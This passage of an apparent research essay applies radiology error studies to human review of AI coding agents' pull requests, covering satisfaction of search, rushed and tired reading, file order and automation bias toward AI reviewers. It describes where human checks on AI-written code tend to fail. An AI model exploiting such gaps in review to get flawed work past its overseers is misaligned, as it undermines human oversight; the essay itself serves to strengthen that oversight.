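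Readers had to look away from the X-ray to use the written checklist, so the group tried a spoken one (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016, *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*). The nodule still made the 20 radiologists reluctant to report other abnormalities. The midpoint of their hit rates fell from 46% to 40% when the nodule was present, about the same drop as in the 2015 study without a checklist.

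Describing the search aloud worked better. In the main analysis of the 2000 study, readers who did so were no less accurate when a nodule was present, although a more detailed comparison still found a small effect. The researchers suggest that talking made readers more deliberate but let them keep their usual way of searching, which a checklist might force them to abandon. This compares separate studies, so differences between the readers could also have contributed.

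Computer prompts that helped readers find a lung nodule didn't help them find other abnormalities. *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues, 2007) tested 16 readers with prompts that marked every added nodule and nothing else. Readers reported more of the nodules than in an earlier study without prompts. But adding a nodule still lowered the area under the ROC curve for the other abnormalities, from 0.68 to 0.65, and the readers' criterion for reporting was stricter than in the earlier studies (p = 0.052). Code reviewers drawn to places flagged by software may likewise get no help finding defects elsewhere.

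Removing the first target once someone finds it seems to help them find the second, at least in simple laboratory searches. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared. In another experiment, people who later saw the same display without the first target found the second as often as if it had always been the only one. Doctors can't remove a nodule just to get a clearer X-ray, but an agent can fix an obvious flaw and return the change for another full review.

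### An experiment on comments from earlier reviewers

Radiology research predicts that reviewers who flag an obvious flaw in a code change will report fewer of its subtle defects than reviewers who see the same change without that flaw. Later studies suggest they will also raise fewer false alarms.

The closest published test is *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), in which 85 developers each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change had two bugs of one kind and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs, and the rest saw no comment. The researchers expected the comment to help reviewers find the second bug of that kind but distract them from the bug of the other kind.

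The comment on the first change was about a missing check for null, a value that means "nothing" and can crash a program that tries to use it. The comment on the second change was about a wrong result in an unusual case.

| Subject of the comment | Remaining bug | Found with comment | Found without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null value | Same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null value | Wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
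| Wrong result | Same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong result | Null value | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Developers don't usually check for null values passed into a function, because they expect the calling code to do so. The comment reminded them to check. Spadini and colleagues didn't find that reviewers were significantly worse at detecting different bugs, and saw no reason to hide earlier comments from them.

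This is good evidence that a comment can help reviewers find more of an unusual kind of bug, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't make them miss other bugs. In both changes, reviewers who saw the comment found fewer bugs of a different kind from the one it mentioned. Across the two changes, they found 27 of 43 (63%), while reviewers who didn't see it found 30 of 42 (71%). By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from a drop of 28 percentage points to a gain of 11. That range includes no effect as well as a drop as large as the ten points in the forest task. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger study would find a trivial effect at most, but their sample is too small to establish this.

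Developers who saw somebody else's comment also hadn't yet found a flaw themselves, so they had less reason to feel that they had done their job. The researchers had asked them to find as many bugs as possible, which may also have kept them searching.

Spadini and colleagues found that finding one bug had no significant effect on a developer's chance of finding a second. An experiment on the order of files in a review also found no link between detecting one planted defect and detecting another (p = 0.888). But good reviewers tend to find more defects overall, so those who find one should be more likely to find the other. If finding one also made people miss the other, the two tendencies could cancel out. Separating them requires comparing reviews of the same change with and without the obvious flaw.

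### Why code reviewers might respond differently

A diff is divided into files and functions, so a reviewer can comment on one and then read the next. In an X-ray, the structures overlap and nothing marks where one part of the search ends. A reviewer who works through a diff in order should therefore find it easier to resume searching after a comment than a radiologist does after finding an abnormality. The divisions are less likely to help when the second defect depends on how several files work together.

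Radiologists also learn habits for searching an image, which may be why an imposed checklist worked less well than having them describe the search aloud. Code reviewers have no standard reading order, so a checklist might disrupt them less. But they also have no established routine for returning to the unread part of a change after stopping to write a long comment.

An obvious flaw could even make reviewers more careful. In the forest task, finding one face gave no reason to expect another, but a careless mistake in an agent's code may give reviewers reason to check the rest more closely. *Looks Fine to Me* reported a short-lived improvement after visible failures, which is consistent with this, but the evidence was weak and concerned separate tasks.

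An experimenter could test the prediction by adapting the radiology design. One group would review a change with a subtle defect, and another would review the same change with an obvious flaw added. If both groups found the subtle defect equally often, the prediction would be wrong. Some versions should contain no subtle defect, to measure false alarms. A record of which files reviewers read after their first comment would help show whether they had stopped early or become more reluctant to report defects.

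The experiment would need about 370 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 48%, if each person reviewed one change. Both groups together would have almost nine times as many people as Spadini and colleagues tested. Fewer reviewers would be needed if each person reviewed many different changes, some with an obvious flaw and some without.

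## Reading speed, workload and order

Reviewers may also stop searching early because other changes are waiting. If AI coding agents submit more pull requests than a reviewer can comfortably read, the reviewer has to read faster, work longer or leave some code unread. In radiology, a small experiment suggests that rushing causes misses. In a very large trial, readers who set their own pace showed no sign of detecting fewer cancers later in a session.

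### Reading at twice the usual speed

In a 2015 pilot experiment, researchers measured how quickly five radiologists usually read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They then randomly assigned each radiologist 12 scans to read at that speed and 12 of similar difficulty to read twice as fast. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports at their usual speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed (10% and 27%, p = 0.032). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

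The true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points, by a rough calculation that treats the reports as independent. We can't tell whether rushing changed the radiologists' d′ or their criterion without false-alarm rates.

Muroff and Berlin examined the published work on reading speed and found that many articles rely on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* They warn against applying such results to all radiology practices.

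Clinical records cover far more cases, but they make the effect of speed hard to isolate. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes records in which errors were associated with *longer* reading times, the opposite of what the experiment found, probably because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors.

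The radiology findings predict that code reviewers will miss more defects when they have half their usual time to read a change. The evidence that misses would increase is moderate, because it comes from a randomised comparison, but the evidence for how much they would increase is weak. An experimenter could test the prediction by giving reviewers the same changes, some with planted defects, and halving the time allowed for a random subset of reviews. Equal miss rates in a large enough study would count against the prediction.

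Reviewers who take longer than usual won't necessarily catch more errors. Someone reading a twenty-line diff may already have enough time, and making people slow down didn't remove the prevalence effect in laboratory searches.

### Busy shifts in clinical records

Studies of workload usually don't separate the effects of speed and tiredness. A reviewer who has two hours for 12 changes can spend ten minutes on each, but only five if the queue grows to 24. The session is the same length, so any extra misses would probably come from rushing. If the reviewer instead works for four hours at the original pace, tiredness is the more likely cause.

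*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) analysed 643 errors that radiologists at an American hospital made when reading brain and spine scans. The radiologists made 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, and 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.26 times the first, or 126% higher, not "226% higher" as the paper states. The rate was only 2.07 on shifts with more than 90 scans, though there were few such shifts.

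Despite its title, the study shows only a correlation. The team didn't adjust for other differences between quiet and busy shifts, which lasted from 6 to 12 hours. It also chose the cut-offs that separated the error rates most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. But busy shifts may include more simple scans, which would make any harmful effect of volume look smaller.

Hanna and colleagues' *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* reports a similar pattern in 2.9 million examinations, using the quality records of a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, a review of the research, serious errors in these examinations were more common on longer and busier shifts, and towards the end of shifts. The review also covers a study in which trainees working more than ten hours made major errors in 2% of their reports in the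 last two hours, compared with 1% earlier.

The number of cases someone reads in a year measures practice as well as workload. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) describes a test of 116 radiologists in which those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year scored worse than those who read more. Reducing code reviewers' workload may therefore also reduce their practice.

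The radiology records most comparable to code review may be those of CT colonography, a colon scan that takes about half an hour to read. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) covers 5,191 scans read by seven radiologists at two hospitals. The radiologists found polyps, later confirmed by endoscopy or surgery, in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day and 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. The odds of finding a confirmed polyp fell by 7% with each successive scan.

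At one hospital, the radiologists also sped up, from about 20 minutes for the first scan to 16 for the fifth and later ones. At the other, their reading time stayed the same, so rushing can't be the whole explanation for the fall in polyps found. Tiredness might be the whole explanation, but staff may also have moved the most worrying scans to the front of the queue, although both hospitals normally read scans in date order. Nobody knows how many polyps the radiologists missed, so their sensitivity didn't necessarily fall.

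### After a day's work

Researchers can rule out differences between cases by having people read the same images when fresh and when tired. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists and trainees on 60 bone examinations, half of which showed fractures. Each participant read the set once before a day of clinical work and once after one. The area under their ROC curve was 0.885 before work and 0.852 after it, according to *Fatigue in radiology*. In the two-curve model, this corresponds to a fall in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5.

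*Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, by Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell, also found that radiologists were less accurate at finding lung nodules on CT scans after a day of work (p = 0.025), although their search time didn't change. A tired reader can therefore become less accurate without hurrying, but these experiments can't separate the effect of the work from that of the time of day.

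Rest doesn't always measurably improve accuracy. In *Take a break*, radiologists who took a break during a two-hour session reading three-dimensional mammograms felt less tired than those who didn't, but their accuracy wasn't significantly different. The researchers note that the readers' experience and the number of cases may have hidden an effect.

### The CO-OPS trial

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss more aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists call this kind of decline a vigilance decrement and have reproduced it in many laboratory tasks. If it also happens in breast screening, radiologists should miss more cancers towards the end of a batch.

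The CO-OPS trial tested the effect of reversing the order in which the second reader views a batch of mammograms. In England, two people read every woman's mammograms, usually in the same order, so any decline in vigilance would affect both of them on the same women. If the second reader starts from the other end of the batch, the mammograms one reader sees last are the ones the other sees first. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 37,724 batches to the same or reversed order and involved 360 readers at 46 screening centres.

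| | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Recalled for tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of the differences was significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain that large. The result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision.

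By itself, this shows only that reversing the order didn't help. Readers might still have become less vigilant, with the reversed second reading failing to make up for it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore looked at individual readers. The odds that a reader detected a cancer were almost identical for the first case and the fortieth (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Over the same 40 cases, the share of women a reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers were raising fewer false alarms while finding about as many cancers.

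This is strong evidence that time on task does not by itself make readers miss cancers, at least over short sessions. The median batch had 35 cases, and reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes.

### Longer sessions

Many readers in the trial worked through several batches in a row. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used these readers' records to follow runs of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. This time the researchers also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. Sensitivity didn't change over the run, but the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

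These comparisons are observational, and readers decided when to stop, so some may have taken a break just before their accuracy would have fallen. The team found that recall rates fell in sessions of every length, which rules out some differences between readers but not the effect of choosing when to stop. That choice may itself help readers stay accurate. In an airport study that the team describes, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

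In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed Norwegian records of 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and found a small decline. The first two rows below are from their statistical model, and the last two are calculated from the first two.

| | 10th case in a session | 150th case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers reported | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| Healthy women flagged | 5.2% | 4.1% |
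| d′ | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The radiologists' criterion rose, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue hardly changed. Per 10,000 women, they missed about one more cancer and raised 110 fewer false alarms at the 150th case than at the 10th. The sensitivity figures leave out cancers that both readers missed, so true sensitivity is lower. Median reading time fell from 35 to 23 seconds, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that this accounted for 17% of the drop in cancers reported.

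Both teams connect their results to the prevalence effect, which could build up as a reader sees many healthy women in a row. In the English records, breaks partly reversed the fall in recalls. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more.

Radiology research therefore predicts that code reviewers who set their own pace will raise fewer objections as a session goes on, while their d′ holds steady for an hour or two. The evidence is strong for mammography but only moderate for code, because a mammogram takes about a minute to read and a pull request can take much longer. The colonography records suggest that demanding cases might cause an earlier decline, and the workday experiments suggest that d′ does eventually fall.

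To test this prediction, an experimenter could plant defects at random positions in reviewers' queues and let the reviewers work at their own speed. The queues would also need some changes without defects, to measure false alarms. If d′ fell within the first hour, the prediction would be wrong.

### Larger changes

A limit on lines per hour alone doesn't account for the added risk of reviewing a larger change. Someone who reads 300 lines in half an hour and someone who reads 1,200 lines in two hours both read 600 lines per hour, but the second reviewer has more to remember and more places to stop early.

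Few experiments have tested the effect of a code change's size on review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) covered 139 papers and found that researchers had mostly evaluated tools and methods for supporting reviewers without involving human participants.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested a related question with 28 developers and students. Half of them reviewed a single pull request that combined a new feature with a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The other half reviewed the same code as two separate pull requests. Those who got the separate requests reported fewer false defects and looked more often at the surrounding code. They didn't find more real defects or understand the purpose of the changes any better.

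This experiment varied how the work was divided but not how much there was, so it can't show that reviewers do better with less code. With 14 people in each group, it could also have missed a worthwhile improvement in detection. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer vulnerabilities in changes that covered more directories. This could be an effect of size, but such changes may also have been more complicated.

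Radiology error research predicts that reviewers will miss a larger share of the defects in larger changes, mainly because they leave more of the code unread. CT scan studies offer some support, since radiologists' gaze covered only about a quarter of the lung, but the evidence from programmers is weak. To test this, an experimenter could put the same function, with the same planted defect, in a short change and a long one, and allow the same time per line for both. If reviewers found the defect equally often in both, size alone would not explain why they miss more in larger changes.

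### The first file and the last

Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a file's place in this list affects the chance that a reviewer finds a defect in it. The 106 participants, mostly software developers, each reviewed a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the two files by renaming them.

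One defect was a corner case, a mistake that affects only a value at the edge of a range. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one option in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost, then continued into the next option and doubled that cost.

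| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

Position clearly affected detection of the corner case. For the missing break, the difference was in the same direction but could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from a 10-point disadvantage for the first file to a 28-point advantage. An 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference would require about 460 people in each group, so this study can't rule out that position affects such defects.

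The combined results suggest that a file's position has a general effect. Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Of those who found only one, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. This is consistent with reviewers losing attention or ending their search early, but they may have spent some of the extra time on the first file getting used to the code. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention fades or that the earlier files use up their working memory, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

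When asked whether position had influenced their result, 73% of participants said no for the corner case and 76% said no for the missing break. Each person had seen only one order, so they had nothing to compare it with. Their answers are still a reason not to rely on reviewers to notice and correct for the effect themselves.

The same researchers looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Later files received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. Comment counts don't measure defects found, and a reviewer who has explained a problem in the first file may not repeat the explanation in the fourth. But the pattern shows that the imbalance also occurs in real projects.

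This can be reconciled with the CO-OPS trial, where a case's position had no effect on cancer detection. A radiologist must make a separate decision about every woman in the batch, including the last, whereas a code reviewer makes one decision about the whole change and can approve it after only glancing at the final file.

The prediction for order is that reviewers will find fewer defects in files near the end of a change. Of the four predictions, this one has the most direct support because the experiment tested programmers, but the experiment used only two defects and five short files. A stronger test would put many kinds of defect in every position and use changes of different lengths. If reviewers found most kinds of defect as often in the last file as in earlier ones, the corner-case defect would look like an exception.

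## What happens when software reads first

By the time a developer opens an agent's pull request, the automated tests have usually run and an AI reviewer may have commented. A developer with a long queue has good reason to rely on both. Radiologists use comparable software, which marks suspicious areas on an image or gives the whole case a score. Correct output often helps them, but incorrect output leads them to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of a warning, when checking for oneself would have shown it was wrong.

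### Marks and silence

A mark shows the reader where to look, and its absence gives the reader a reason to look less. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, they looked at the cancerous area for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer. They detected cancer more accurately in about the same time, so the narrower search was more efficient overall and would be a handicap only when the AI hadn't marked the cancer.

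Searching less after a tool finds nothing can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a tool flags 80% of defective code changes and 10% of sound ones. When it flags nothing, the odds of a defect are multiplied by:

(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22

If one change in 20 is defective overall, only about one in 86 of the unflagged changes will be. A reviewer with limited time should spend less of it on the unflagged changes, and will occasionally miss a defect as a result. Those misses alone don't show automation bias. Testing for it requires an experiment that compares how people judge the same cases with and without the tool. To decide whether the tool is worth having, researchers also have to count the cases where it was right.

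### X-rays wrongly called normal

Bernstein and colleagues (2023) invented the output of an AI system so they could control its mistakes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal" for each X-ray and believed it came from a real product. The researchers mislabelled 12 X-rays, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy cases as abnormal.

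The researchers also varied how they presented the labels. They told the radiologists that the AI's results would be either kept on file or deleted. In one session, a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI labeled an X-ray abnormal.

| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy cases flagged when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
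| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row covers the same X-rays as the others, so the radiologists had judged most of these cancers correctly on their own. They were more accurate with correct labels than with no labels.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Six radiologists took part, but the researchers excluded one who suspected the study's real purpose, so each miss rate comes from 20 readings. The plausible range for the 33.0% figure is 21.5% to 46.9%.

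The evidence about how the AI's results are presented is even weaker. Keeping the results on file made radiologists more likely to agree with a false "abnormal" (p = 0.03), perhaps because they didn't want a record of overruling the AI. The difference in misses could be due to chance. The box was associated with fewer misses (p = 0.04), even though it never appeared on the X-rays that the AI wrongly cleared. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the box saved effort on other cases. However, the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

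In an earlier comparison by Alberdi and colleagues, readers using older detection software reported a cancer 21% of the time when the software failed to mark it, compared with 46% for a separate group without the software.

### Less looking, and fewer reports

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

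For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. But readers can't have known when the AI was wrong, and the set included only six healthy cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, so the study could easily have missed a similar change in those.

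With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had falsely marked, up from 21% without it, so they weren't simply obeying the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged something in that mammogram without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

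So the readers reported less both when the AI missed a cancer and when it marked healthy tissue. A rough calculation from the medians for these 28 cases suggests that their criterion rose by about 0.7 and d′ fell by about 0.3. The AI may have made them stricter, but the round without AI always came first, so they might have been stricter in the second round for some other reason.

Long experience seems to help radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but it hasn't fully protected them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,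 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

Whether an aid reduces misses overall depends on how often it is right. Let q be the share of defects that the tool flags, g the rise in reviewers' hit rate for those defects, and l the fall in their hit rate for the rest. The tool increases the number of defects found if:

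q × g > (1 − q) × l

If reviewers' detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on the defects a tool missed, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers on cancers, a tool that flagged 90% of defects would need to raise detection of the flagged defects by only 3.6 points to break even. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI reviewer they tested caught 71.9% of the known bugs in a benchmark. A tool that flagged that share of defects would need to raise detection of them by about 12.5 points.

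*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate nearly to that of breast specialists. This is compatible with Taib and colleagues' results because they deliberately filled almost half of their test set with the AI's mistakes.

### Using AI too little and too much

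Radiologists can also give an accurate AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged their estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

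The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their average performance, whereas showing them the clinical history did. Their answers moved towards the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions improved their performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer and harmed the performance of those who were confident.

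In the researchers' model, this results from two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy deserved, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If they had made only the first mistake, AI assistance would still have improved their diagnoses. The second can make diagnoses worse because people count some of the same evidence twice.

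The same code reviewer can make both mistakes. Suppose a reviewer reads a change and puts the odds of a defect at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), and an AI reviewer then finds nothing. If the AI's evidence were independent of the reviewer's, its clean result might divide the odds by four, to 1 to 16 (6%). A reviewer who gives that result half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale) only halves the odds, to 1 to 8 (11%), and remains too suspicious.

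But perhaps the same persuasive description reassured both. The AI's result then adds little information, and the correct odds might be 1 to 5 (17%). The same reviewer's estimate of 11% is now too low. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions or code comments, so this kind of overlap does occur.

People may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

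### Developers who started with an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers start from an AI review. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small Java and Python programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs. One of the worst converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Twenty-nine developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they began with a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they began with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but presented it as automated.

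| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had identified. With the AI review, they reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted problems, which two independent developers had rated as the most severe. The AI review made no statistically significant difference to how long they took or how confident they were.

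ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers working alone found about 50%. If the two had tended to find different problems, developers with the AI review should have reached about 71%:

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

Reviewers who were given ChatGPT's review found 50% of the issues, very little more than the review had already identified. Tufano and colleagues think the AI review drew their attention away from the rest of the code. In support of this, reviewers who worked without it commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who had it commented on 371.

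Both results could occur without bias. ChatGPT may have caught the problems that developers would have found anyway, leaving only the hard ones. And people who start from the same list of comments and keep most of it will comment on many of the same lines, however widely they search. To test for bias, the researchers would need to compare how often developers with and without ChatGPT's review found the problems it missed.

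The third condition gives some reason to doubt that the distraction was severe, because the perfect review doesn't seem to have made developers report fewer other problems. The average perfect review listed four planted problems, which developers kept, and they reported another 5.6 of their own. Developers working alone reported about 5.7 problems besides the planted ones (7.7 in total, of which roughly two were planted).

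The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. Judging by the regression results, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem.

### Evidence with newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the GPT-4 experiment with 2026 models. Yang and colleagues still cited the original in October 2026 as the controlled evidence on excessive trust in AI reviews. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's suggestions with 447 human review comments and lists controlled experiments on human-AI collaboration as future work.

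AI reviewers are now much better at finding bugs, so the balance of gains and losses has probably shifted in their favour. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the share of bugs caught by the best model rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. But human reviewers also have more reason to trust a more reliable tool when it is wrong, and nobody has measured how much worse they become at finding bugs themselves.

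Evidence on review time is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) describes a randomised test with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests which found that pull requests took longer to close after a company introduced automated reviews. Time alone can't show whether a review was shorter because the reviewer wasted less effort or because they checked the code less carefully.

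Reviewers report that AI has changed what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the 322 who answered a question about this change, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. In interviews, some developers who trusted AI to remove many of the defects said they could review at this level with less worry. This division of labour is sensible as long as the AI catches the detailed bugs, but there may be no one else looking for the ones it misses.

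### The cost of a wrong all-clear

Radiology research predicts that when a tool wrongly clears a change, reviewers will miss more of the change's defects than they would without the tool. They may check every cleared change less carefully, but this leads to extra misses only when the tool is wrong. The evidence that this applies to AI reviews is moderate, because several small radiology experiments agree but the one experiment on programmers is ambiguous.

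An AI review that finds no problems should be least informative about defects that depend on other parts of the program. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were worse at detecting these defects, and Paul and colleagues found the same for human reviewers in Chromium OS. If AI and human reviewers share this weakness, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is sound.

Automated tests differ because, by definition, they miss every silent defect, so a passing result can't help a reviewer find one. If it makes the reviewer less careful, it can only make silent defects more likely to be missed. Tests may still be well worth having because they remove other defects. It isn't known whether passing tests reduce scrutiny. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly always made further checks after the required ones passed, and the study had no comparison group without the required checks.

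AI comments on minor problems could have a similar effect to a clean review. A developer who sees six remarks about naming may assume that the AI also looked for security holes and found none. The computer prompts described earlier marked lung nodules but didn't help radiologists find anything else.

### Does reading first help?

An obvious precaution is to read the case before seeing the tool's output. The reader then searches without knowing which areas the tool ignored, and forms an opinion to compare with the tool's. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers use AI reviews only after their own inspection, although they didn't test that order. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading first the easiest protection available against being swayed by someone else's answer.

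A simulation led by the same radiologist gives this advice little support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in three phases at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The AI rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion, but the researchers had secretly changed 30% of its ratings by one category. Radiologists saw the rating before deciding on some mammograms, and on others they saw it afterwards and could revise their answer.

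| | Followed wrong AI rating seen first | Revised towards wrong AI rating seen second |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating alone | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI rating and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Reading first reduced the error rate by only about two percentage points. By a rough calculation that treats each decision as independent, the true effect could range from a 12-point reduction to an 8-point increase. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reading first, because a radiologist who saw the AI's rating first might have chosen the same wrong category without it, whereas the second column counts only people who abandoned a correct answer.

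Heatmaps were associated with a much larger reduction, but the heatmap phase always came last, so practice could explain some of the difference. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

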